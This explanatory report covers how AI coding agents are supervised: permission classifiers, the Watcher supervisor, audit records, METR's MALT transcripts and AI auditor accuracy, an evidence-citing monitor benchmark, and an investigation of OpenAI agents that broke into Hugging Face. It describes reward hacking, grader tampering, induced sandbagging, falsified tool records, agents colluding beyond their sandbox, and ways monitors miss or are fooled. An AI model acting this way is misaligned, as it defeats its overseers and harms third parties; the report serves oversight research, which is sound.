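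Apollo's supervisor did worse without the agent's own messages, while Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read them. These results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic describes adding the messages and the command output together, so either could have caused the drop. Apollo planted its failures in existing transcripts, so the agent's messages may have visibly contradicted its actions and been an easier clue than they would be in real work. I don't think either result settles whether supervisors should see these messages.

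Apollo has published error rates for Watcher, measured on 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. The default configuration caught 92.9% of failures with a severity of 8 to 10, including all of those at 9 and 10, and blocked none of the harmless actions (severity 1 to 3).

Watcher will probably do worse than this in practice. Apollo used these evaluations to choose Watcher's models and thresholds, so the results partly reflect tuning to the test. The headline rates also leave out severities 4 to 7, where the decision is hardest. A researcher labelled just over 100 actions by hand, and Apollo then used language models to label thousands more based on those judgments. Claude and GPT models did this best, but Watcher's default judges are also Claude and GPT models, so a blind spot that these families share could affect both Watcher's verdicts and the labels used to score them.

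Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for companies, argues that combining models from several developers gives a supervisor that doesn't share the agent's biases. Apollo has found GPT models too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. The default configuration uses a GPT model for the quick scores and a Claude model for the final decision. But when the agent is Claude Code running a Claude model, a model from the same family makes the final decision. A company that wants a judge less similar to the agent can choose another model.

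Watcher also has monitors that periodically reread part of the session, for example to detect an agent drifting from its task. They can use slower, more capable models because the agent doesn't have to wait for their verdict before running a command.

### Compared with a person who approves nearly everything

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. They may have been careless, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they do push back sometimes. But rejecting a plan may only mean they wanted a different design.

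Anthropic reports an experiment that provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

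The results also show that a tired human adds little as a second layer. Auto mode let through 116 of the commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16.

The experiment has limits that favour auto mode. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose production database is at stake may read each command more carefully. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas the classifier's misses in real use are mostly actions the user hadn't agreed to. Engineers know what they meant by "clean up" better than any model, and a test with planted commands can't measure that advantage.

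Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a language model graded the sessions. Users had also mostly chosen their own mode, so those who approve by hand may do riskier work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

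Whether auto mode improves safety depends on what a user did before. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, and for those users a classifier that catches most dangerous actions is a large gain. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reads every command, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

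### What an investigator could find later

Suppose the company discovers three months later that the deleted folder held the only copy of something, and someone outside the team has to find out why the deletion went ahead.

Refusals are easier to trace than approvals. Claude Code lists the actions that its classifier has denied, and a company can have each refused command sent to its own program. In most sessions the stated reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but a reviewer can still compare the command with the text of the rule.

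Approvals leave much less of a record. Claude Code can export a record of each decision, but this feature is off by default, and the text of the command is included only if a further setting is turned on. When Claude Code allows an action without asking anyone, the record normally gives the source as "config". That label covers the user's own rules, company policy, the permission mode and inherently safe tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that the record doesn't show which of these applied. The record also has no field for the classifier's verdict or its reasons.

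With these exports and a copy of the old settings, an investigator could perhaps work out by elimination that the classifier approved the deletion, but not why. In most cases the classifier never gave a reason, because the quick check answers with one word. Running the classifier again on the same material wouldn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic has changed both the model and the rules since March and the answer might now be different.

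Approvals are also harder to review than refusals, and better logging would only partly fix this. A reviewer can check a refusal by testing one command against one rule. To check an approval, the reviewer must confirm that none of several dozen rules applied or, if one did, that the user's words amounted to consent. That requires the whole conversation and the state of the project at the time. A blocked engineer also has a reason to complain at once, while an approval may get no attention until something breaks.

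Human approvals are hardly better documented. When an engineer clicks "Yes", Claude Code records that a person accepted the action, but not why. The investigator can at least ask that person for their reasons.

Watcher's review dashboard shows the full transcript of a session with grades and explanations beside each message, and Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* promises an audit trail of every action. A deletion that Watcher allowed can therefore have a written assessment attached. An investigator would have to establish whether that assessment came from the check that allowed the deletion or from a monitor that reread the session later, because the monitor's explanation may differ from the check's original reason. The transcript is more useful because a reviewer can test either explanation against it.

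The reliability of these records also depends on who holds them. Claude Code stores its transcripts as files on the machine where it runs, and one of the classifier's default rules forbids the agent to write to them, so the supervisor is partly responsible for protecting the record of its own work. A company can reduce this dependence by exporting the records to its own server and preventing individual developers from redirecting the export. Watcher stores sessions on either Apollo's servers or the customer's. The customer's server is preferable in a dispute about Watcher's performance, because otherwise Apollo holds both the verdicts and the evidence for them. In every case, software on the developer's machine supplies the record, so the storage system's own log is better evidence of which files disappeared.

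## How often AI auditors are right about agent transcripts

An investigator who uses an AI auditor to search old transcripts needs to know how often it is right. Measuring this requires transcripts that people have already reviewed and labelled. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published such a collection, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). METR had begun using AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no reliable way to check them.

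### What MALT contains

MALT holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, which worked on 403 software and research tasks. METR focused on two kinds of misbehaviour that can spoil a test of an agent's ability. In reward hacking, an agent earns a good score by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. The billing agent would be reward hacking if it rewrote the program's tests until they passed. In one of METR's examples, an agent asked to speed up a model's training skipped the training and submitted the original model. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately underperforms, for example by making mistakes so that it seems weaker than it is.

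To find reward hacking, METR looked for odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had AI models sort some of the transcripts. People then read every candidate. In total, METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts. They confirmed a behaviour of interest in 1,676 and found the other 1,014 harmless. METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 transcripts are harmless, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong.

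That 6% is too high for a fair test of an auditor. A good auditor that correctly flagged the mislabelled transcripts might appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%, because those flags would count as false alarms. METR therefore tested its monitors only on the transcripts that people had reviewed.

The reward hacking in MALT is mostly natural, meaning nobody told the agent to cheat, but there are only 103 such transcripts. METR tried to produce more by instructing models to cheat, but this didn't work very well.

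METR searched its existing transcripts for sandbagging and found no natural examples of most types, including the most serious. It did find 32 runs in which an agent gave up early. In one, the agent had used only half of its allowance on a task that people and other models can complete. But an agent can give up without meaning to hide anything, so METR doesn't treat these runs as proof of sandbagging.

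METR therefore induced sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. METR chose this model because it followed such instructions far more consistently than the alternatives and because Anthropic made the model's raw reasoning available. The reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made the auditor's job too easy, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. A typical sandbagging transcript in MALT thus shows a model underperforming on instruction, with edited reasoning. METR warns that many of these examples are obvious and may be unrealistic.

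### METR's original results

METR's monitors read the transcripts after the runs had ended, which makes them AI auditors in the sense used here. Because the transcripts were long, METR split each one into pieces and put the first five messages in front of every piece so the auditor would know the task. The auditor gave a score from 0 to 10, with a reason.

To turn scores into alerts, someone has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but flags more harmless work. METR estimated that its researchers could cope with an auditor that flagged about 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, its best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

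METR also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best auditors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These figures look more impressive than 87% and 78%, partly because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would produce more alerts than anyone could review.

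When METR hid the agents' chains of thought, the auditors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. They still detected reward hacking about as well, probably because the cheating was visible in the agents' code. However, few of the reward hacking transcripts had visible reasoning to hide, so the reward hacking result is less certain.

Some of the misses were surprisingly simple. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a calculation faster instead interfered with how the scoring program measured time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as auditor, scored the transcript 0. Its written explanation specifically denied that the agent had tampered with any timers, so someone who read only the explanation would have been falsely reassured.

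METR expects better instructions and stronger models to prevent many of these failures. It used the same unrefined instructions for every model and suspects this is why Claude models did poorly as auditors.

### The 2026 rerun

A year later, after METR had relied on AI analysts to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the tests with newer models in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano as auditors, both of which METR had also tested, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

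At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them caught a case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system that solves a programming problem, changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now give it 100%. The auditors missed some trickier cases.

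The sandbagging result is close to METR's 78%, although the auditors included models a year newer. This may be because some of these transcripts contain too little evidence for even a more capable model to judge them correctly. For example, METR labelled some runs because the agent had reasoned about what kind of task it faced, which can be innocent.

According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item about the study, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor in 2025, with 87% recall. If both figures are right, much of the apparent improvement on reward hacking came from something other than newer models. Differences in the choice of transcripts or the auditor's settings could have contributed, and so could chance. With 103 cases, a measured recall of 87% is compatible with a true rate of about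 79 to 92%.

Newer models may also have seen some of the MALT transcripts in training, which would give them an advantage they wouldn't have on a company's own transcripts. METR has published 7,179 of the MALT transcripts online, where models trained since then could have picked them up. It held back the rest, partly to prevent this.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspected different wording would have worked, but kept close to METR's instructions so the results would be comparable.

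Such refusals leave gaps in what a company's auditor covers. If a company replaces the model behind its auditor with a newer one, the new model might refuse to read the very transcripts that describe misbehaviour. If the company's software counts a missing verdict as "no alert", its reports will then show fewer alerts than before. The company needs a rule for unread transcripts, such as sending them all to a person, just as Claude Code blocks an action that its classifier fails to judge.

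MALT's tasks are mostly tests that METR uses to measure ability, and agents may behave differently when they work for customers. Hall and Thompson therefore added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took for real users. Overall, they found that AI auditors detect several kinds of bad behaviour fairly well, but that trying to catch every case produces more and more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a separate test of AI monitors, found the same trade-off in most of the models it covered. Open-source models missed more misbehaviour than the others.

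### Why most alerts can be false

How a 5% false-positive rate affects reviewers depends on the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour. Suppose a company audits 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misbehaviour, using an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

In this example, 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the auditor flags 800 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which adds 4,950 false alerts. Only 800 of the 5,750 alerts, or about 14%, are therefore real. This share is the auditor's precision, which measures how far an alert can be trusted. Its recall, the share of bad transcripts it catches, is 80%.

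The same auditor can have very different precision in different collections of transcripts:

| Share of the 100,000 transcripts that are bad | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The first row resembles many test sets. *RH-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses 167 hacking and 167 honest transcripts from MALT. Equal numbers make it easy to compare auditors, but a company would get much lower precision in practice than on a balanced test. METR warns that the proportion of misbehaviour in MALT doesn't show how common misbehaviour is, because of how it selected the transcripts.

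OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study. That ratio depends on the base rate, which is the share of transcripts that are bad. With the error rates in the example, it would arise if 4% of the transcripts were bad. If only 1% were bad, the same auditor would raise about 12,400 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

The alerts also take time to check. Reading the 7,230-word log of the search for presidents' birthplaces takes about half an hour. At that pace, checking 5,750 alerts would take one person about 360 eight-hour days. The reviewer is also likely to tire, and may start to dismiss alerts, because six out of seven turn up no problem.

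Still, the auditor makes bad transcripts much easier to find. A reviewer who reads the 5,750 flagged transcripts can confirm up to 800 bad ones, while 5,750 chosen at random would contain about 58. That saves a lot of reading for an investigator who wants many examples of misbehaviour. The 200 bad transcripts among the 94,250 unflagged ones are the bigger concern for a company that needs to catch every case.

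When misbehaviour is rare, lowering the false-positive rate greatly increases the share of alerts that are real. At 0.5% instead of 5%, the auditor in the example would raise only 495 false alerts, and about 62% of its alerts would be real if its recall stayed at 80%. But a stricter threshold usually lowers recall, and METR says there is "significant room for improvement" where reviewers can accept very few false positives. Its auditors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few useful places to put a stricter threshold.

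### Measuring how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every instance of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. This estimate is possible even when most alerts are wrong, because someone who knows how many false alerts to expect can subtract them without knowing which ones they are.

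In the example, the auditor flags 5,750 of 100,000 transcripts, or 5.75%. Those flags come from two groups:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence is another word for the base rate, which the company wants to discover. Solving for it gives:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.0075 / 0.75, which is 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. They usually write it in terms of specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, which here is 0.95:

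(0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01

The correction works only if the company knows both error rates, which it can learn by running the auditor on cases that people have labelled and that resemble the transcripts under audit. When misbehaviour is rare, a small mistake in the false-positive rate matters a lot. Suppose the company assumes a false-positive rate of 5%. If the true rate on its own transcripts is 4%, the real prevalence is 2.3%, more than twice the estimate. If the true rate is 5.5%, the real prevalence is only about 0.3%.

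Even MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts are too few to measure an auditor's false-alarm rate precisely enough to estimate rare misbehaviour. If an auditor flags 5% of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly lie between 3.8 and 6.5%. The estimate that 1% of transcripts are bad could then be anything from zero to about 2.5%. This uncertainty matters less when misbehaviour is common, because if 10% of transcripts were bad, the estimate would fall between roughly 8 and 11%. Hall and Thompson's favourable verdict is therefore more convincing for frequent problems than for rare ones.

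A company can do better by having people read a random sample of its own alerts. If they read 200 of the 5,750 and find that 28 are real, the number of real alerts is probably between about 570 and 1,120. Dividing by the recall of 80% gives a prevalence of 0.7 to 1.4%, which is much narrower than the first range. The reading takes about 100 hours. The company no longer has to assume a false-positive rate, but it still needs an estimate of recall from another source.

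Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If the share of flagged transcripts rises from 5.75 to 6.5%, the formula gives a rise in prevalence from 1 to 2%. This holds only if the auditor's two error rates stayed the same, so a company that changes the auditor's model or instructions between measurements can't tell whether its agents or its auditor changed. New kinds of work can also change the error rates. An agent that starts doing security testing, for instance, may produce many harmless transcripts that look suspicious.

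### Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled

A labelled set can contain only misbehaviour that someone noticed or created. MALT has 103 natural cases of reward hacking, so an auditor with 87% recall catches about 90 of them. If METR's searches, its reviewers and the auditor had all missed another 50 cases, the auditor's true recall would be 59%, and no result on MALT would reveal this.

The prevalence correction has the same weakness. Imagine a second company with 100,000 transcripts. It has the same 1,000 bad transcripts as the first, plus 1,000 in which an agent hid its misbehaviour so well that the auditor can't tell them from harmless work. The auditor flags 5% of these, the same rate as for harmless transcripts. Both companies get 5,750 alerts and calculate a prevalence of 1%, although the second company's true figure is 2%.

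Deliberate sandbagging may well be of this kind. METR expects that real cases could be very subtle, since an agent that imitates a weaker model may produce a transcript that looks like that model's honest work. It advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, even when the auditor can read the chain of thought. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did, even when it went beyond transcripts and examined the models' internal workings or trained them further.

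Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that an auditor that judges transcripts one at a time misses failures that appear only across several transcripts. For example, one weak result on a difficult task proves little, but an agent that does well on every subject except one that its developers consider dangerous deserves a closer look. MALT's labels apply to individual transcripts, so high recall on MALT doesn't show that an auditor would notice such a pattern.

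A person who reads the transcripts an AI auditor ranks highest can sometimes catch what it missed. Anthropic tested its procedure for auditing models before release on three models that committed sabotage. The automated auditor's measurements and report exposed only one of them. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

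A company can therefore use a test on labelled transcripts to say that its auditor, with a particular model, instructions and threshold, catches about 80% of misbehaviour that resembles the labelled cases. If its own transcripts resemble the labelled ones, it can also estimate its review workload and roughly how common that misbehaviour is. It can't conclude that an unflagged transcript is harmless, or that its agents never misbehave in ways the labels don't cover. The average result also doesn't show whether a particular alert is correct. To check that, a reviewer has to see the passages the auditor relied on.

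The company can make its test set more informative by adding misbehaviour it discovers without the auditor, such as a deletion that shows up in a storage log or a customer's complaint. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its monitors missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking, which METR found only because it also used other methods.

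## A benchmark that requires monitors to show their evidence

The tests on METR's transcripts score an auditor's verdict on each whole transcript, so an auditor that flags the right transcript for the wrong reason still gets full credit. A reviewer who receives the alert has to find the relevant actions among hundreds. AgentMonBench, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, also scores whether a monitor can identify those actions.

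Researchers had measured this ability before. The TRAIL benchmark contains 148 agent transcripts with 841 labelled errors. Under its strictest score, a monitor gets credit for an error only if it gives both the right location and the right type (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best method identified the step at fault in 45% of 126 failed runs, compared with 12% for random guessing.

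In AgentMonBench, monitors have to find decisions that an agent made by itself and that the user would want to check. These include errors as well as decisions that may turn out to be fine.

### Three kinds of decision

The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 software tasks. The billing program can serve as an invented example for all of them.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor notices choices that the user's instructions leave open. The researchers take complete descriptions of programs, delete four or five requirements from most of them, and leave the code unchanged. The 100 tasks contain 484 deleted requirements. Suppose the description of a billing program said that three failed payments suspend a customer's account, and the researchers cut that sentence. The code still suspends accounts, so the monitor should report the undocumented rule, ask the user whether they want it, and cite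 the lines of code that apply it.

In SilentSwap, the description stays complete but the code no longer follows it. For example, the description might say that the program subtracts discounts before it calculates tax, but the code now subtracts them afterwards. Each program contains five such changes, and its existing tests pass with all five in place, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss all 500 changes. To confirm that each change is real, the researchers added a test that passes on the original program and fails on the altered one.

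FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user eventually objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only the part of the session before the objection. In a hypothetical session, an engineer asks an agent to move the billing data, the agent moves only the last two years of invoices to save time, and the engineer later complains. The monitor has to identify the decision to leave out the older invoices, explain why it matters, and cite one or two items as evidence. An item is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result.

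AI models drafted many of the labels, and people reviewed them. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 92.4% of the deleted requirements, 93.6% of the changed behaviours and 93% of the sessions. In FeedbackTrace, reviewers changed the proposed evidence in 36 of 100 sessions. The researchers started from complaints, so FeedbackTrace contains no decisions that users failed to notice, which may be the ones where a monitor is most useful.

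### How the graph works

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the material before a monitor reads it, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model. For a transcript, it works like this:

1. The software divides the transcript into units of evidence, each with its original text, its position and an identifier. The billing agent's 412th command and the result form one unit. If the agent then writes that the old test data was no longer needed, that paragraph is another unit.
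2. It groups units into behaviours. A behaviour joins what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. The software matches these through explicit links, such as the identifiers of tool calls, and doesn't try to interpret the text.
3. It collects the behaviours that belong to one task into a scope.
4. It adds relations between scopes, for example where one task follows another or refers back to it.

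For program code, the units are mostly single statements, and a behaviour combines a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if three payments have failed, suspend the account". Each function is a scope, and the relations show which functions call each other or pass data to each other. A whole program would be too much to read, so the software ranks the files by how well they match the task description. The monitor chooses some of these files, and the software displays the most relevant functions with their immediate neighbours.

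The monitor, a language model, decides what the user should check only after that. Its finding must cite units or lines of code, and the software verifies that they exist and that the monitor opened any code it cites.

A person who doubts the finding can therefore go from the citation to the original command without relying on anyone's summary. Because the rules are fixed, running them again on the same transcript produces the same graph, which makes mistakes easier to trace. If the decisive command is missing from what the monitor saw, the rules or the choice of files left it out; otherwise, the monitor misjudged it. If a language model had summarised the transcript first, the person would also have to check the summary, which might be different on a second run.

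Fixed rules can still lose information. For instance, the graph leaves out a user's message if no agent action or reply is attached to it, even though the message may explain what the user wanted.

### What the graph improved

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with the graph. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores run from 0 to 1, with the score without the graph before the arrow and the score with it after. Scores marked with an asterisk are averages of two AI judges' ratings, and fixed rules determined the rest.

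| Task for the monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify deleted requirements* | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.22 |
| Locate the code for them | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.36 |
| Locate changed behaviour in the code | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.29 → 0.41 |
| Explain what changed* | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.14 → 0.16 |
| Cite evidence for the decision a user objected to | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
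| Describe that decision* | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

The scores for deleted requirements are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If the researchers deleted five requirements and a monitor reports eight as missing, four of them correctly, its precision is 4/8, or 0.5, and its recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Its F1 score is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.

A monitor must name the right file and function to locate a changed behaviour, and its score then depends on how closely the lines it cites match. Explaining changes is scored more harshly, with 1 for explaining all five changes in a program, 0.5 for four and 0 for three or fewer. For user objections, the citation score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one labelled item.

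Sol's largest gain was 0.21, in locating changed behaviour, while its score for explaining the changes stayed the same. The graph helped Sol cite the code more precisely, but apparently not understand it better. Part of the gain could come from how the graph labels each piece of code with its function, since the score depends on naming the right one. However, RepoGraph, an older tool that also organises code by function, left Sol's score at 0.46.

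Sol cited the right evidence in 61 real sessions with the graph and 55 without it. For a single model, a difference of six sessions could be due to chance, though all eight models improved on this measure. A model can also improve on this measure without giving better evidence overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, cited a labelled item in 58 sessions with the graph and 54 without it, but the judges rated its evidence as slightly less adequate overall (0.57 with the graph, 0.59 without), and its descriptions of the decisions did not improve.

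The AI judges also disagree sometimes. When Sol worked without the graph, one judge gave it 0.54 for finding the right code for the changes, and the other gave it 0.32. In 40 of 48 comparisons, the judges agreed on whether the graph helped. The scores that depend on fixed rules are therefore safer to rely on.

### What the monitors still missed

Even with the graph, no model cited a labelled item in more than 61% of the real sessions. The labels don't list every valid choice, so a monitor might sometimes have cited other evidence that was just as good. But the best model at describing the decision, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored only about 0.52.

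Longer sessions were harder. Across three models that read the original transcripts, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the share for the longest third to 53%.

Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on CatchBench that a low score doesn't show whether the record lacked the necessary evidence or the monitor failed to use it. Sun and colleagues therefore checked what evidence was in view when three of the monitors failed. The labelled evidence was in view for every failure in the real sessions and for roughly 70 to 80% of failures in the other two parts. Better search would fix some of the remaining cases, but most failures came from poor judgment.

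Stronger monitors might do better. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to low, and they did not test GPT-6 Astra.

In other respects the main test was easier than real supervision. The monitors knew from the instructions that every session contained a decision to find and that every altered program contained exactly five changes. In a separate test, three models had to say whether there was anything to report. This test used 50 cases with something to report and 50 without for each part of the benchmark. On real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of the cases that deserved attention and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, flagged 94% and 84%, so its alerts gave the user almost no information about which cases deserved attention.

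### A trial with a working agent

The researchers also gave the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as part of a set of tools that prompt it to review its own work. In one case, Codex had to make a program send fewer requests to an outside service and then check the live connection. The program's four checks all passed. Without the review tools, Codex reported that the connection worked. With them, it traced the response to a stored copy, found that the program had made no live request, and told the user that the connection had not been tested.

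Codex disclosed the main problem to the user in all five cases with the tools and in none without them. But the researchers chose the cases and ran each setup only once. The tools also included checklists and reminders, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement. Codex was also reviewing its own work, which made it a more careful worker agent rather than an independent supervisor.

### What a citation can't establish

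A monitor's finding can cite the right passage and still misrepresent it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which examines AI search tools, describes claims that appear in the cited source but omit an important qualifier or reverse the source's meaning. A monitor could make the same mistake if it cited an agent's plan to delete a folder as proof that the agent deleted it. A reader can catch such errors by checking the cited passage, which takes much less time than reading the whole transcript.

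A citation also doesn't show how the monitor reached its verdict. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures separately whether an AI system cites the right source and whether that source influenced the answer. It tests influence by removing the source and asking again. A monitor might react to an alarming word and choose a plausible citation afterwards. This matters more to a company that wants to know whether the monitor will recognise the next case than to someone checking a single finding, who can see whether the cited command supports it.

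The record a monitor cites may be incomplete. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' activity at the level of the operating system and compared it with the transcripts. In one run, an agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The transcript showed the agent running one short program to look up seven titles, but the system's record showed that the program had connected to the reference database 35 times. A monitor's citation of that action could be accurate and still reveal little about what the program did. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* describes a related problem, in which an agent test reports success although the stored records are not enough to determine whether the claimed result occurred. An agent that writes its own record can also falsify it, and a citation to a false entry looks the same as any other.

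Finally, a monitor whose citations are all correct may still have overlooked something. Financial auditors face the same problem. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warns in an earlier edition of its standard on sampling that confirming a company's recorded debts can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. To find those, an auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping records, and check whether every delivery appears in the books. For an agent's deletions, the storage system's own log can be that source.

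## The Hugging Face attack, investigated with AI analysts

Researchers can count what an AI auditor misses in labelled transcripts because they already know the answers, but nobody has those answers after a real incident. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers tried to reconstruct the attack. They had far more evidence than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts.

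### What the agents did

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a given program through a specified flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't allow this, though the test's creators meant it to.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agents with impossible tasks came across each other while looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

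Within hours, the group had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had cheated to get. Most of the attackers mainly hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

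Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but very few held back for that reason. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted anyone. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

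Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone who could read the 7,230-word log in half an hour would need more than 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. OpenAI let them use it for free, and they estimate that they spent about $400,000 in API credits, the units in which customers pay for a model. Much of the work took the form of sweeps through the whole collection:

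1. Sol read every stretch of every transcript with one question in mind, such as whether the agent had tried to deceive a person.
2. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and graded its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another Sol agent read the entries with the highest grades and a random selection of the others, looked up the context and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read the report and checked some of the passages themselves.

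They ran twelve such sweeps, along with many smaller analyses in which Sol agents often directed other agents. These produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The AI analysts had reduced decades of reading to a few weeks' worth, but the investigators had only six days, so they could make little use of the results from three of the twelve sweeps.

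### What the analysts got wrong

Some mistakes were simple. One analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the material, so none of them knew the whole story.

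The analysts also missed falsified tool records, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. An early search for deception found none of them. The investigators discovered the problem on their last visit and ran a dedicated search, which still missed several cases that they found in other ways. They therefore expect the true share to be somewhat higher. All the examples they found were small and easy to spot, but they can't rule out more careful falsification that left no obvious trace.

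Other searches raised false alarms. One looked for agents that had considered alerting a person and flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real. People can check ten cases by hand, but not every claim in a thousand pages.

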